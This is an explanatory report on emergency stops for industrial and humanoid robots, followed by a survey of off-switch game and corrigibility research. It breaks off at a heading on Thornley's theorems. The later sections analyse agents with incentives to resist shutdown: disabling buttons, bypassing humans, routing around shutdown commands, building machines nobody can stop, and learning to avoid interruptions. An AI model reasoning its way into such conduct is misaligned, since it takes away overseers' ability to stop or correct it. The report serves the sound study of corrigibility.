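Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026), who work for Siemens, describe a typical Siemens design in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*. The emergency stop button sends a signal to a safety controller, which opens two heavy-duty switches, called contactors, in the motors' power supply.

The stop must not depend on the software that moves the robot, because that software may be what has gone wrong. The robot in Ding and colleagues' experiment also had an obstacle detector that could halt it, but they did not count the detector in their safety analysis because they had not established that it was independent.

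The Siemens design has two channels. Either contactor can cut the power alone, so the stop still works if the other one welds shut. Suppose each contactor has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being stuck when somebody presses the button. If they failed independently, both would be stuck only once in a million presses. But they may fail from a shared cause, such as a manufacturing fault or an overheated cabinet. One of the two methods Siemens used to calculate reliability assumes that a tenth of failures are shared. In this example, that raises the chance of both being stuck to about 1 in 10,000, which is only ten times better than with a single contactor. The design doesn't require both channels to trigger before the machine stops, because a needless stop on a factory floor usually only wastes time.

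Two channels are of little use if one can fail unnoticed, so the controller compares the button's two signals and checks that the contactors open. These checks should reveal at least 99% of dangerous faults.

The wiring is also fail-safe. The machine runs only while it receives a signal, and pressing the button interrupts that signal, so a cut cable stops the machine just as a press would. Perez describes the same principle in chemical plants, where it once exposed an attack. In 2017 investigators found malware, later named Triton, designed to reprogram the emergency shutdown controllers at a Saudi petrochemical plant. They discovered it because it had accidentally sent the controllers into their safe state, which shut down the plant.

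Finally, the robot stays stopped until somebody deliberately resets it. A worker has to clear the area, release the button and then confirm the restart at a control panel. Otherwise, one worker could restart the robot by releasing the button while another was still reaching into the machine.

### What a failure rate per hour means

A dangerous failure leaves a machine running normally but unable to stop on command. ISO 13849-1, a standard for safety controls, groups the rates of such failures into performance levels from a (worst) to e (best). The table shows what three of them mean for robots that run day and night:

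| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time to a failure, one robot | Failures a year among 1,000 robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| c | Fewer than 3 in a million | Over 38 years | Up to 26 |
| d | Fewer than 1 in a million | Over 114 years | Up to 9 |
| e | Fewer than 1 in 10 million | Over 1,140 years | Up to 1 |

The Siemens design has a calculated rate of 7.35 failures per billion hours, or one in about 15,500 years for a single machine. The other calculation method gives 12.4 per billion for the same equipment, so these figures are useful for comparing designs but are not precise forecasts.

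ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots, used to require performance level d for all safety functions. The 2025 edition sets a default level for each function, according to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*. Automatic protective stops, such as those triggered by a light curtain, still need level d, but emergency stops now need only level c. Designers can depart from the defaults if they do a fuller risk assessment.

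The red button can be allowed to fail more often than the light curtain because an emergency stop also depends on somebody noticing the danger and reaching the button in time. People fail to do this far more often than contactors fail, so better hardware would add little.

The new edition also requires a separate "normal stop" for uses such as ending a shift, so that workers have less reason to use the emergency stop for routine jobs. On 7 September 2026 the European Union listed the standard under its machinery law, so regulators presume that a robot that follows the standard meets the legal safety requirements the standard covers.

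### Three ways to cut the power

IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories. Universal Robots' *Glossary* explains what they mean for a robot arm, and wenglor's *Stop Category* gives the rule about emergencies:

| Category | Power to the motors | What the arm does | Allowed in an emergency? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cut at once | Brakes every joint as fast as possible and may leave its path | Yes |
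| 1 | Cut once the arm is still | Slows down along its path | Yes |
| 2 | Stays on | Comes to a controlled halt | No |

A category 0 stop depends on the fewest things working, since it works even if the arm's control software has crashed. Category 1 is gentler, but the controls must keep working for a moment longer. Category 2 leaves the motors powered after the halt, so a fault could set the arm moving again while somebody is beside it. That is a good reason to exclude category 2 from emergency use, but the exclusion is a problem for robots that need power to stay upright.

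### When stopping does harm

Shortly before 5 a.m. on 27 February 2026, Steven McCluskey fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station, near Boston. His shirt caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. According to Perez, surveillance video shows riders passing for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button. Two briefly pulled at him and moved on. A transit employee stopped the escalator at 5:21, and McCluskey died ten days later.

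Boston's transit authority then ran a campaign to remind riders about the buttons. When the same escalator trapped a woman in July, someone pressed a stop button within about two minutes, though publicity about McCluskey's death may have helped as much as the campaign.

People are also more likely to press a conspicuous button needlessly. In a routine stop, an escalator can slow down over as much as 1.5 metres so that riders keep their balance, but an emergency stop is immediate and can throw them down the steps. A gentler emergency stop would protect those riders but drag trapped clothing further into the machine. Washington's transit authority at first did not publicise its buttons because it feared that pranksters would cause falls. It put up prominent signs only after a rider was strangled by clothing caught in an escalator. Most falls are much less serious than a strangling, so the signs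 seem right even if they lead to some pranks.

In a chemical plant, an abrupt stop can cause the disaster it was meant to prevent, because the running process keeps heat, pressure and reactive chemicals under control. If a reaction gives off heat, operators may need to shut off the supply of chemicals first and keep the cooling pumps running until the contents are safe. Cutting all the power would stop the pumps too. Engineers therefore work out the shutdown order in advance. Trained operators and automatic valves carry it out, with relief valves and physical containment in case they fail.

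Somebody or something still has to start the shutdown sequence. At DuPont's plant in La Porte, Texas, in 2014, alarms signaled high pressure, but the operators attributed it to a common problem with condensate in the pipes. The real cause was methyl mercaptan, a toxic chemical, and its release killed four workers.

A machine can also become dangerous after it has stopped. In July 2013 an engineer parked an oil train on a slope above the Canadian town of Lac-Mégantic. The hand brakes alone could not hold it, so it also relied on air brakes, which needed a running locomotive. That night the locomotive caught fire, and firefighters shut it down, as railway instructions directed. The air pressure leaked away, the train rolled into the town, and the fire and explosions killed 47 people. The parked train was safe only while it had a supply of energy, and the same is true of a standing humanoid,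 which needs power to keep its balance.

### A robot that needs power to stand

A humanoid on two legs balances by constantly adjusting its joints. A category 0 stop cuts power to those joints, so the robot would fall, possibly onto the person who pressed the button. Ding and colleagues call this the "fail-passive gap", because machine-safety standards are based on the assumption that a machine without power is harmless.

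One study of the problem used a Unitree G1, a commercial humanoid, which moved small cubes in a cell of 3 by 1.5 metres. A light curtain guarded the open side. If somebody broke a beam or pressed the emergency stop, a safety controller sent a wireless command to the robot, and the robot's own software brought it to a balanced standstill.

For the humanoid's emergency stop, engineers can calculate a failure rate only up to the point where the command leaves the controller. The two contactors in the Siemens design contribute 1.45 failures per billion hours. In the humanoid, balancing software takes their place. It runs on an ordinary computer that isn't rated for safety, and nobody has established how often the software fails. The failure rate of the whole chain is therefore unknown, however reliable the button is.

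To test how the robot responds to losing its signal, the team broke the connection in four ways, three times each. In all 12 trials, the robot reached a stable stand in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds without falling. This is encouraging but weak evidence, since a robot that fell in one stop out of five would still get through 12 trials without falling about 7% of the time.

Stopping a humanoid faster doesn't always make it safer. If it brakes too hard, it may topple. If the command arrives while one foot is in the air, it has to finish the step before it can stand still. The legs accounted for up to a second of the response time, which affects how far away people must be. The standard formula for placing a light curtain is

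S = KT + C

where S is the minimum distance from the curtain to the danger, K is 1.6 metres per second for a walking person, T is the total stopping time, and C is an allowance for a hand reaching through the beams. Ding and colleagues put the worst-case T at about 1.1 seconds, which makes KT about 1.8 metres. But this uses the normal wireless delay of up to 39 milliseconds. If the connection fails, the robot may not react for 192 milliseconds, so T should be nearly 1.3 seconds and KT about 2 metres. That is a lot of space around such a small cell, and the formula assumes that the robot isn't walking towards the person.

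The stop category of the robot's halt is also unclear. Ding and colleagues tentatively compare it to category 1, but the motors stay powered while the robot stands, which fits category 2, the one not allowed for emergency stops. A robot that halted and then sat or lay down could switch off its motors and meet category 1, but it would need clear floor space and more time. Until it was down, a software fault or an empty battery could still make it fall.

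### Predicting whether a stop will work

Humanoids typically respond to an emergency stop with one fixed manoeuvre, whatever they are doing at the time, according to *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026). The paper, published in September, proposes a method called Safe-Stop that first checks whether a safe stop is possible from the robot's present state. It has three learned parts:

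1. A stop policy controls the joints to bring the robot to a halt.
2. One estimator predicts the probability that this policy will succeed, and learns from the results of earlier attempts.
3. A second estimator judges whether the robot can still recover from its physical state. It learns through a Hamilton-Jacobi method, which works backwards from later states to determine which earlier ones could still lead to safety.

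If both estimators indicate that a stop is feasible, the robot attempts it. Otherwise, it switches to damping, in which the motors resist movement without holding a position. The robot then sinks to the ground more slowly than if it went limp. The stop policy and the estimators don't depend on what the robot was doing beforehand, so engineers can use them for different tasks without retraining them.

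Requiring both estimators to agree that a stop is possible makes the robot attempt fewer impossible stops but fall needlessly more often. If each estimator were wrong 5% of the time, independently of the other, the robot would attempt only 0.25% of impossible stops but give up on nearly 10% of possible ones. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much worse an uncontrolled fall is than a damped one, and on whether anyone is close enough to be hit.

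Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, trained a neural network to predict whether a robot could stop in a standing pose without falling or hitting anything. They recorded a Unitree G1 as it took an object from a conveyor and carried it to another place. They then replayed moments from these recordings in a simulator, triggered a stop at each one, and noted the result. To save simulation time, they tested more densely around the kinds of states that the network had previously got wrong.

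These are results from simulation at four thresholds, where a miss is an unsafe stop that the network classed as safe:

| Threshold | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.47 | 0.6% | 38.0% |
| 0.51 | 3.5% | 11.7% |
| 0.53 | 6.0% | 6.4% |
| 0.57 | 18.5% | 1.1% |

On five new recordings from the physical robot, the monitor missed 5.9% of unsafe moments and raised false alarms in 30% of safe ones. Sun and colleagues defend this caution on the grounds that a miss can destroy the robot. But they also want the monitor to trigger stops automatically before the robot gets into trouble, and a robot that stopped in nearly a third of its safe moments would get little work done.

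In most of the unsafe stops in simulation, the robot didn't fall but was standing still when its upper body hit something as it moved into the stopping pose. The risk was highest while it was picking up or putting down the object. The fixed manoeuvre was therefore dangerous because it ignored the robot's surroundings, and the results are weaker evidence of whether the monitor can predict a fall in mid-step. The monitor was also less reliable on unfamiliar floors. When the simulated floor had more grip than usual, the robot tripped in new ways, and the monitor missed 25% of unsafe stops, up from 11%.

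Sun and colleagues argue that catching over 99% of unsafe states satisfies SIL 2, a safety rating roughly equivalent to performance level d. They are probably relying on the SIL 2 limit for equipment that has to act less than once a year, which allows up to one failure in 100 uses. Machines that people work beside every day normally have to meet SIL 2's hourly limit of one failure per million hours. If a robot relied on the monitor once an hour, a miss rate of 0.62% would exceed that limit by a factor of about 6,200. Ding and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the earlier paper, now say that a learned monitor alone cannot provide the evidence required for certification.

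### A draft standard for balancing robots

Existing standards don't fully cover these machines. BSI, Britain's standards body, points out that the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes robots that balance actively, while ISO 10218 doesn't address the risks of mobility. The European edition, CEN's *EN ISO 10218-1* (2025), marks the hazards of moving machinery as "Not covered".

A new standard, ISO 25785-1, is meant to fill the gap. According to ISO, it will cover industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power, whether they have two legs, four legs or wheels. It will apply only in workplaces that exclude the public or restrict public access. It will not cover household, medical or military robots, or robots that a person steers continuously. A second part will deal with how companies install the robots it does cover.

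The standard was a working draft in June 2025 and a committee draft by June 2026, so national standards bodies still have to comment and vote on later drafts before ISO can publish it. It will need to define a safe state for a robot that cannot safely lose power, and specify how a manufacturer should prove that the robot reaches that state. Home robots come under a different standard, ISO 13482, whose revision was in its final approval phase in June 2026.

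### The lawsuit against Figure AI

Robert Gruendel, former head of product safety at the humanoid maker Figure AI, sued the company on 21 November 2025 in a federal court in California. He claims Figure fired him days after he raised safety concerns with its executives (Bloomberg Law, *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks*, 2025). Figure told CNBC that it had dismissed him for poor performance and that his allegations were false.

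Gruendel alleges that Figure cancelled the certification of an emergency-stop function at the request of its engineering leadership, according to the newsletter Pascal's Chatbot Q&As. He also alleges that employees stood close to the robots without the required barriers, training or reliable emergency-stop controls, according to Mike Kalil's blog post *‘Skull-Cracking Force’*.

Even if the first allegation is true, it is unclear how much protection the certificate would have given. Ding and colleagues' work suggests that Figure could have certified the button and the electronics behind it, but not the robot's ability to stay upright after a stop. The alleged lack of barriers would matter more, because barriers keep people at a distance, which protects them even when a robot falls.

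## The off-switch game: when a machine has reason to let people stop it

A factory arm does not protect its power supply, because its software does not predict what would happen if someone pressed the off-switch. An agent that plans ahead might disable the switch as a step toward its goal, if it can work out that it won't reach the goal once it is off. Engineers building such an agent have to make the switch reliable and also ask whether the agent has any reason to leave it alone.

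### Why a goal can be a reason to avoid shutdown

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, summarises the problem as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". A coffee-fetching robot can resist shutdown simply because it predicts that nobody will get coffee if it is off, even if it has no fear of death.

Hudson (2026) shows in *Corrigibility Transformation* how hard it is to remove this incentive. An agent on a grid earns a reward for reaching a target square, but on the way it must cross a square that may trigger a request to shut down. A button elsewhere on the grid disables these requests. The agent's best plan is to go straight to the target and refuse any request. If its designers forbid refusal, the best plan is to detour to press the button first. If they reward it for shutting down, the best plan is to trigger a request on purpose.

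Researchers disagree about how general this incentive is. Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, argues that it applies to almost any goal that an agent treats as settled, because the possibility that people will intervene reduces what the agent can expect to achieve. A goal of protecting human welfare would rule out killing the people who hold the switch, but not quietly making them less likely to use it. The philosopher Gallow, whom Clark cites, is more doubtful, finding that randomly chosen desires produce only mild biases. Gallow would not give better than even odds that an agent will promote its own survival. Clark replies that an early shutdown must hurt any goal that takes time to achieve, but concedes that this shows only the direction of the incentive, not its size. An agent with a weak incentive might not bother to disable a switch.

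### Three possible moves

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, asked what kind of agent would leave its switch alone. Russell was one of the four authors. Their game has a robot, a human and one proposed action, which is worth an amount U to the human. U is positive if the action helps and negative if it harms. The human knows U, while the robot has only probabilities for it. The robot's aim is to benefit the human, so both receive the same payoff:

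| Robot's move | Human's response | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once, bypassing the switch | None | U |
| Switch itself off | None | 0 |
| Propose the action and wait | Allow it | U |
| Propose the action and wait | Switch the robot off | 0 |

Suppose the human judges correctly, allowing the action when U is positive and switching the robot off when it is negative. Waiting then produces U or 0, whichever is larger, which mathematicians write as max(U, 0). The robot doesn't know U, so it has to compare averages weighted by its probabilities, written E:

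value of acting = E[U]

value of switching off = 0

value of waiting = E[max(U, 0)]

For any value of U, max(U, 0) is at least as large as both U and 0. Its average is therefore at least as large as both E[U] and 0, so waiting is never worse than the better of the other two moves. Waiting is strictly better if the robot assigns some probability to the action helping and some to it harming.

The result depends on a link between the human's decision and U. If a random fault, such as a lightning strike, stopped the robot half the time, exposure to the fault would be worth only half of E[U]. The robot would have reason to protect itself against lightning while keeping the human's switch working.

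### A worked example

Suppose a household robot is about to throw away a pile of papers. It estimates a 70% chance that they are rubbish and a 30% chance that the owner needs them. Throwing them away is worth 10 to the owner in the first case and −20 in the second.

acting = 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1

waiting = 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7

Waiting is better by 6, which is the average harm that the owner's veto prevents.

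Now suppose the owner gives the wrong answer with probability e, whether or not the papers matter:

waiting = 0.7 × 10(1 − e) − 0.3 × 20e = 7 − 13e

This is more than 1 as long as e is below 6/13, or about 0.46, so an owner who is only slightly more reliable than a coin toss is still worth asking.

The picture changes as the robot becomes more confident. If p is its probability that the action is good, g the gain when it is good and b the loss when it is bad, and if acting is better than doing nothing, then waiting pays while

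e < (1 − p)b / (pg + (1 − p)b)

With the same gain and loss as before, this gives:

| Robot's confidence that the papers are rubbish | Value of acting | Value of waiting if the owner never errs | Waiting pays while e is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 | 7 | 46% |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 99.9% | 9.97 | 9.99 | 0.2% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | Never |

A robot that is certain gains nothing by waiting and loses 10e on average if the owner can err. The calculation uses only the robot's confidence, so the result is the same even when that confidence is unjustified.

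The owner also has to be available. Suppose the owner always answers correctly but replies only a fraction r of the time, and the robot leaves the papers alone when it hears nothing. At 70% confidence, waiting is worth 7r, so it is better than acting if the owner replies more than one time in seven. At 99% confidence, the owner would have to reply about 98% of the time.

### People who judge badly

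Sometimes a machine should not let a person switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool alone, where it would be irresponsible to show the child an off-switch. The car has little doubt about what it should do, and the child's decision would give it almost no information about whether something was wrong.

For adults, they used a model in which people make most of their mistakes when little is at stake. The probability that the human allows the action is

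1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))

where a larger β means a less reliable human. If β is 5 in the example of the papers, the owner wrongly keeps rubbish about 12% of the time but wrongly discards important papers less than 2% of the time. Waiting is then worth about 6.1, nearly as much as with a perfect judge.

This model overestimates people's judgement in some settings. At the DuPont plant in La Porte, operators misread the alarms with four lives at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls the original assumptions about beliefs and errors unrealistic and works out the robot's choice for any pattern of beliefs or errors, which depends on only five summary statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) tests several other models of imperfect judgement and finds that the robot leaves its off-switch working only if it is uncertain about what the human wants.

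Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculated that a robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence it has, so designers can't solve the problem by making it as uncertain as possible. A robot that is more uncertain than its evidence warrants defers more readily but is worse at picking actions worth proposing, and this loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from.

### Neth's objection

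In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025), the philosopher Sven Neth argues that even a small chance of a misleading answer undermines the guarantee. He adapts an example of Russell's in which Rob, an AI assistant, considers booking an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob's estimate of what the booking is worth to her is spread evenly between −10 and 90, so Rob is 90% sure she would like it. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average, and asking a perfectly reliable Alice is worth 40.5. But Rob might mishear Alice, or she might be lying or deceiving herself. If her answer is misleading with probability e, asking is worth 40.5 − 41e, so Rob does better not to ask once e is above about 1.2%.

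Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already allowed for human error, and the formula for the papers gives the same 1.2% here. Neth adds that the game was attractive because designers who can't write down human preferences correctly could rely on the robot to defer anyway. But once answers can mislead, whether the robot defers depends on its prior, the probabilities it starts with about what people want. Neth thinks a correct prior is presumably just as hard to write down as the preferences.

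Letting Rob hear the answer before deciding doesn't solve this. Rob would never expect to lose by listening, but might not obey. If e is 2%, Alice still has about a 16% chance of liking the hotel when she says no. Because Rob expects her to gain far more from a good booking than she would lose from a bad one, booking against her answer is worth about 2.8 on average. Designers also can't easily make Rob treat every answer as sincere, because an agent needs an accurate model of people for tasks such as playing Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal.

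Neth also questions whether an agent would always want to learn what people prefer. In 1967 I. J. Good proved that free information never hurts, but his theorem covers agents that maximise expected value and are certain to update their beliefs by the rules of probability. Exact updating can require an impossible amount of computation, so a real agent could only approximate it. And an agent that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes may refuse information because it could be misleading. This objection is weaker against the original game. If the human judges correctly and the robot obeys, waiting is at least as good as acting for every possible U, so even a very cautious agent loses nothing by waiting.

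Neth argues against settling for a robot that nearly always defers, because a single failure could be irreversible. Neth borrows another of Russell's examples, a plan to stop climate change that permanently turns the sky orange. An assistant confident enough in such a plan would carry it out without asking first.

### When the robot knows something the human doesn't

The original game also assumes that the human knows everything relevant. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) removed this assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* and found that the best policy is sometimes for the machine to bypass even a perfectly rational human.

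In their example, a person wants an AI assistant to delete some files. The person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The assistant knows whether the code for the job is legacy code, written for version 1.0, or modern code, written for 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
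| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (nothing is deleted) | +5 |

Suppose the assistant always asks and can't say which code it has. A person with version 1.0 should refuse, because running the code is worth −1 on average, and a person with version 2.0 should agree, because running it is worth 2 on average. The average payoff over all four cases is 1.

The assistant does better if it runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. A person who knows this policy can tell from the question that the code is modern, so they will refuse on version 1.0 and agree on 2.0. The average is now (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4, or 1.75. The assistant should therefore not defer when it has legacy code, even though both sides want the same thing and the person makes no mistakes.

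It would be even better for the assistant to describe the code. The person could then approve only the two combinations that work, for an average of 2. Garber and colleagues prove that if the assistant can pass on everything it has observed, always deferring is among the best policies. The same holds if the person already knows everything the assistant knows.

Partially improving the person's information can make the assistant ask less often. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the assistant should always ask if the person can see only the first digit of the version number, but should run one type of code without asking if the person can see the whole number. The average payoff rises from 1 to 1.33, but an engineer who measured safety by how often the assistant asked would conclude that the better information had made the assistant less safe.

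Bypassing the human is best only if the payoff function captures what people care about, and Garber and colleagues warn that it may leave some of this out. In the file example, the case for running legacy code without asking depends on a failed deletion lowering the payoff by only 1. Someone who also objects to programs that run without permission would want a different policy.

They also assume that asking carries no penalty and that the game lasts one round. Later models relax some of these assumptions. In *The Oversight Game* (2025), the agent makes a series of decisions, and the original game is the special case in which the human always checks and can only permit the action or shut the agent down. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) gives both the human and the machine private knowledge and adds a penalty for intervening. Its example is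 a robot that has inspected its workspace and knows of dangers its supervisor can't see.

### When the robot has the wrong goal

All these results assume a robot that is already trying to do what the human wants, which Hudson calls "a difficult open problem". Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows what a programming error can do. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework on which the off-switch game is based.)

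Carey's robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 in half of cases and −50 in the other half. The human knows which case it is and can advise the robot. But there is a 10% chance that the robot's program contains a sign error, which turns the −50 into +54. A robot with this error takes the risky action whatever the human advises. In 5% of all cases, the robot has the error and the risky action is worth −50, which contributes an average loss of 2.5. The other cases are worth at most 2 each, so the human can expect to lose overall.

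Adding a shutdown command does not change what the faulty robot does, because it expects to gain more by continuing. The robot is uncertain which of the two cases it is in, but by its faulty values the risky action is better in both. Uncertainty makes a robot defer only if the robot considers it possible that it should stop.

The human does better if engineers hard-code the robot to obey the shutdown command. The human can then advise the safe action and order a shutdown if the robot ignores the advice, a strategy with an average payoff of 0.9. But if the robot can find a route that avoids the point where it would receive the command, the faulty version takes that route, and the human can again expect to lose.

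Researchers call an agent corrigible if it accepts correction or shutdown without resisting. Carey argues that a corrigible agent needs a small shutdown module, simple enough to verify, that works even when the rest of the program is wrong. The safety controller on a factory robot follows the same principle, but the shutdown module must also withstand an agent that could have a reason to remove it.

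### Russell's defence

Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objects that the robot's uncertainty will end. It could refuse to shut down, learn everything it can about people, and then act on its conclusions. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a blog post that includes an exchange between Yudkowsky and Russell, illustrates this with an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. The AI is uncertain about the colour, but once somebody tells it, it has no further reason to let anyone stop it.

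Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had acknowledged part of this problem. In their game, the human's decision is the only source of information about U. With another source, the robot might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide. A household robot that could find out for certain from the owner's email whether the papers mattered would get 7 without asking and 7 − 13e by asking.

Russell replies that the paperclip AI is certain of something badly wrong, which could happen only if its designers gave the truth zero probability from the start. With a broader prior, it would keep learning. Russell sees no problem if the AI only wants to keep observing harmlessly. If observing might do harm, for example by blocking a railway line, people might object, so the AI has a reason to ask first. Yudkowsky answers that a robot stops asking when it expects no more useful evidence, which can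 happen long before it is certain. He also believes that any learning rule people now know how to write would end up far from human values.

The post concludes that the dispute depends on whether an AI could end up with a wrong model of human preferences that nobody can correct. Carey's example of a sign error suggests that it could, because evidence about which case the robot is in would never reveal the error. Neither Russell nor Yudkowsky shows how likely such errors are.

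Russell argues more broadly that engineers should stop giving machines fixed objectives. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he proposes that a machine's only objective should be to satisfy human preferences, that it should start out uncertain what they are, and that it should learn about them mainly from human behaviour. He answers the objection that a rule for learning preferences is as hard to get right as the preferences themselves by comparing the rule to a method for calculating square roots. Nobody can guess the square root of a trillion-digit number, but people can write a method for calculating it and prove that the method works. This is a fair defence of the research programme, though nobody has yet written the equivalent method for human preferences.

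It is also unclear how to put the required uncertainty into current AI systems. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) expected AI to move back towards modular systems based on logic and probability, in which engineers could write down a prior. But today's leading models are still large neural networks, and Neth notes that nothing in their architecture obviously corresponds to the decision rules in the game.

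The game disproves the claim that any machine with a goal must resist shutdown. Even Clark accepts that the incentive reverses for an agent that is uncertain of its objective, if its uncertainty is well calibrated and the human is rational. But the game is a poor basis for an emergency stop, because a robot's reason to defer shrinks as its confidence grows, and overconfident robots are the ones people most need to stop. Other work, such as *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025), makes deference the agent's highest priority instead of deriving it from uncertainty.

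## Agents designed to accept shutdown: proposals and theorems

An agent that accepts shutdown only because it is uncertain may stop accepting it once it becomes confident. Some researchers have therefore tried to build acceptance into an agent's goals, its learning algorithm or the form of its preferences. They want the agent to accept shutdown even when its goal is wrong and even when it is capable enough to interfere with a switch that engineers have placed outside its reach. Perez judges that this work has made real progress but has not produced a robust solution.

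### What a corrigible agent must do

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, set out the requirements that most later work starts from. A corrigible agent must:

- tolerate, and preferably help with, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off
- not try to manipulate or deceive them
- tend to repair safety measures such as a shutdown button, or at least report that they have broken
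- preserve the programmers' ability to correct it, even as it modifies itself or builds new agents

They then narrowed the problem to a single shutdown button and looked for a utility function, the numerical score an agent tries to maximise, that would meet five conditions:

1. The agent shuts down if somebody presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent the press.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or get somebody else to.
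4. Any agents it builds also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

Soares and colleagues rejected adding penalties for deception or for blocking the shutdown button. The agent would still gain by finding a method its designers had not penalized, and the researchers thought it unwise to run a search that would harm people if it succeeded. They compared adding such penalties to trying to fix a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil.

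### Utility indifference

The simplest design gives the agent a fixed reward, R, for shutting down after somebody presses the off button. Suppose the agent's work is worth 10 units of reward and there is a 20% chance that somebody will press the button. The agent could give up 1 unit to block the button, or trick somebody into pressing it.

leaving the button alone = 0.8 × 10 + 0.2R = 8 + 0.2R

blocking it = 10 − 1 = 9

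causing a press = R

The agent blocks the button if R is below 5 and causes a press if R is above 10. Any value in between works, but the range shrinks as the agent loses less utility by interfering. If blocking reduces its utility by only 0.1, R has to be at least 9.5. If the agent then finds a project worth 50, a reward of 10 is far too low, and the agent has a strong reason to protect itself from shutdown.

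Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, proposed a correction that adjusts itself. Armstrong imagined a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI that turned against people. A very capable AI would simply take control of the detonator first, unless it valued being blown up exactly as much as succeeding. In the version that Soares and colleagues analyse, the agent receives its ordinary shutdown score after a press, plus a correction:

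correction = E[value of working, if nobody presses] − E[shutdown score, if somebody presses]

E is again an average, here conditional on what the agent has done so far. The first term compensates the agent for the work it loses, and the second cancels what it expected to get from shutting down. The agent's expected value is then the same whether or not somebody presses the button. In the example, that value is 10 if the agent leaves the button alone and 9 if it blocks it, so it leaves the button alone, and would do so however small the loss from blocking. The correction grows if a better project comes along. The agent also still shuts down after a press, because the correction does not depend on what it does from then on.

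But the agent has no reason to keep the button working. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that writes the software for automated building machinery. Suppose that making the machines obey the button costs 0.01 in lost time, and that the shutdown score is −100 if they keep running after a press:

| Agent's choice | Value if nobody presses | Shutdown score | Correction | Value if somebody presses |
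|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines obey the button | 9.99 | 0 | 9.99 | 9.99 |
| Machines ignore the button | 10 | −100 | 110 | 10 |

The correction cancels the whole penalty, so the agent saves the 0.01 and builds machines that nobody can stop. Even a penalty of a million would not change its choice. Carey adds that such an agent might dismantle the button if the parts were slightly more useful elsewhere.

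The correction can also give the agent a reason to press its own button. Suppose it gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it just watches, it expects 5. If it builds an arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, and the formula gives 10. The agent therefore builds the arm, even though the arm doesn't affect the coin. An agent that couldn't reach its button might commit to doing damage after any bad outcome, so that people would press the button for it.

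Soares and colleagues thought a different way of reasoning about hypothetical cases might solve the problem with the coin. They considered the agent's neglect of the button harder to fix, because the compensation that causes it is central to the method.

### Learners that ignore interruptions

Many agents learn what to do from rewards. If a supervisor often stops such an agent in one place, it may learn to avoid that place or to disable its stop button. Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, looked for learning algorithms without this tendency. Newspapers called the result "Google's big red button". *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) points out that a kill switch is easy to install, but that it is difficult to train an agent that doesn't learn to avoid it.

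Two standard algorithms, Sarsa and Q-learning, differ in what they learn from. After each step, both update their estimate of how good that step was:

Sarsa: reward + value of the action the agent actually takes next

Q-learning: reward + value of the best action it could take next

Suppose a warehouse robot can deliver a box through a yard, for a reward of 10, or along a corridor, for a reward of 6. The supervisor stops it on half of its trips through the yard, and it earns nothing on those trips. Sarsa averages the rewards the robot received and values the yard at 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, so the robot learns to use the corridor, where the supervisor doesn't stop it. Q-learning ignores the forced stops, because stopping was never the best action available, and values the yard at 10. The robot therefore keeps using the yard, where the supervisor can still stop it.

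Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is already safely interruptible, which means roughly that interruptions during training don't change how good its final behaviour is. They also showed that Sarsa needs only a small change to become safely interruptible, which is to learn from the action its own policy would have selected instead of the one the supervisor imposed.

The result depends on treating a stop as an action that somebody imposes on the robot. If the robot's model of the world includes a "switched off" state in which it earns nothing, entering the yard leads to that state half the time, and Q-learning also values the yard at 5. Hudson similarly objects that the approach works only if the agent's description of the world leaves out both the agent and the shutdown signals. That omission may be acceptable for a simple warehouse robot, but an agent that can plan around its off-switch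 presumably models both.

### Thornley's theorems

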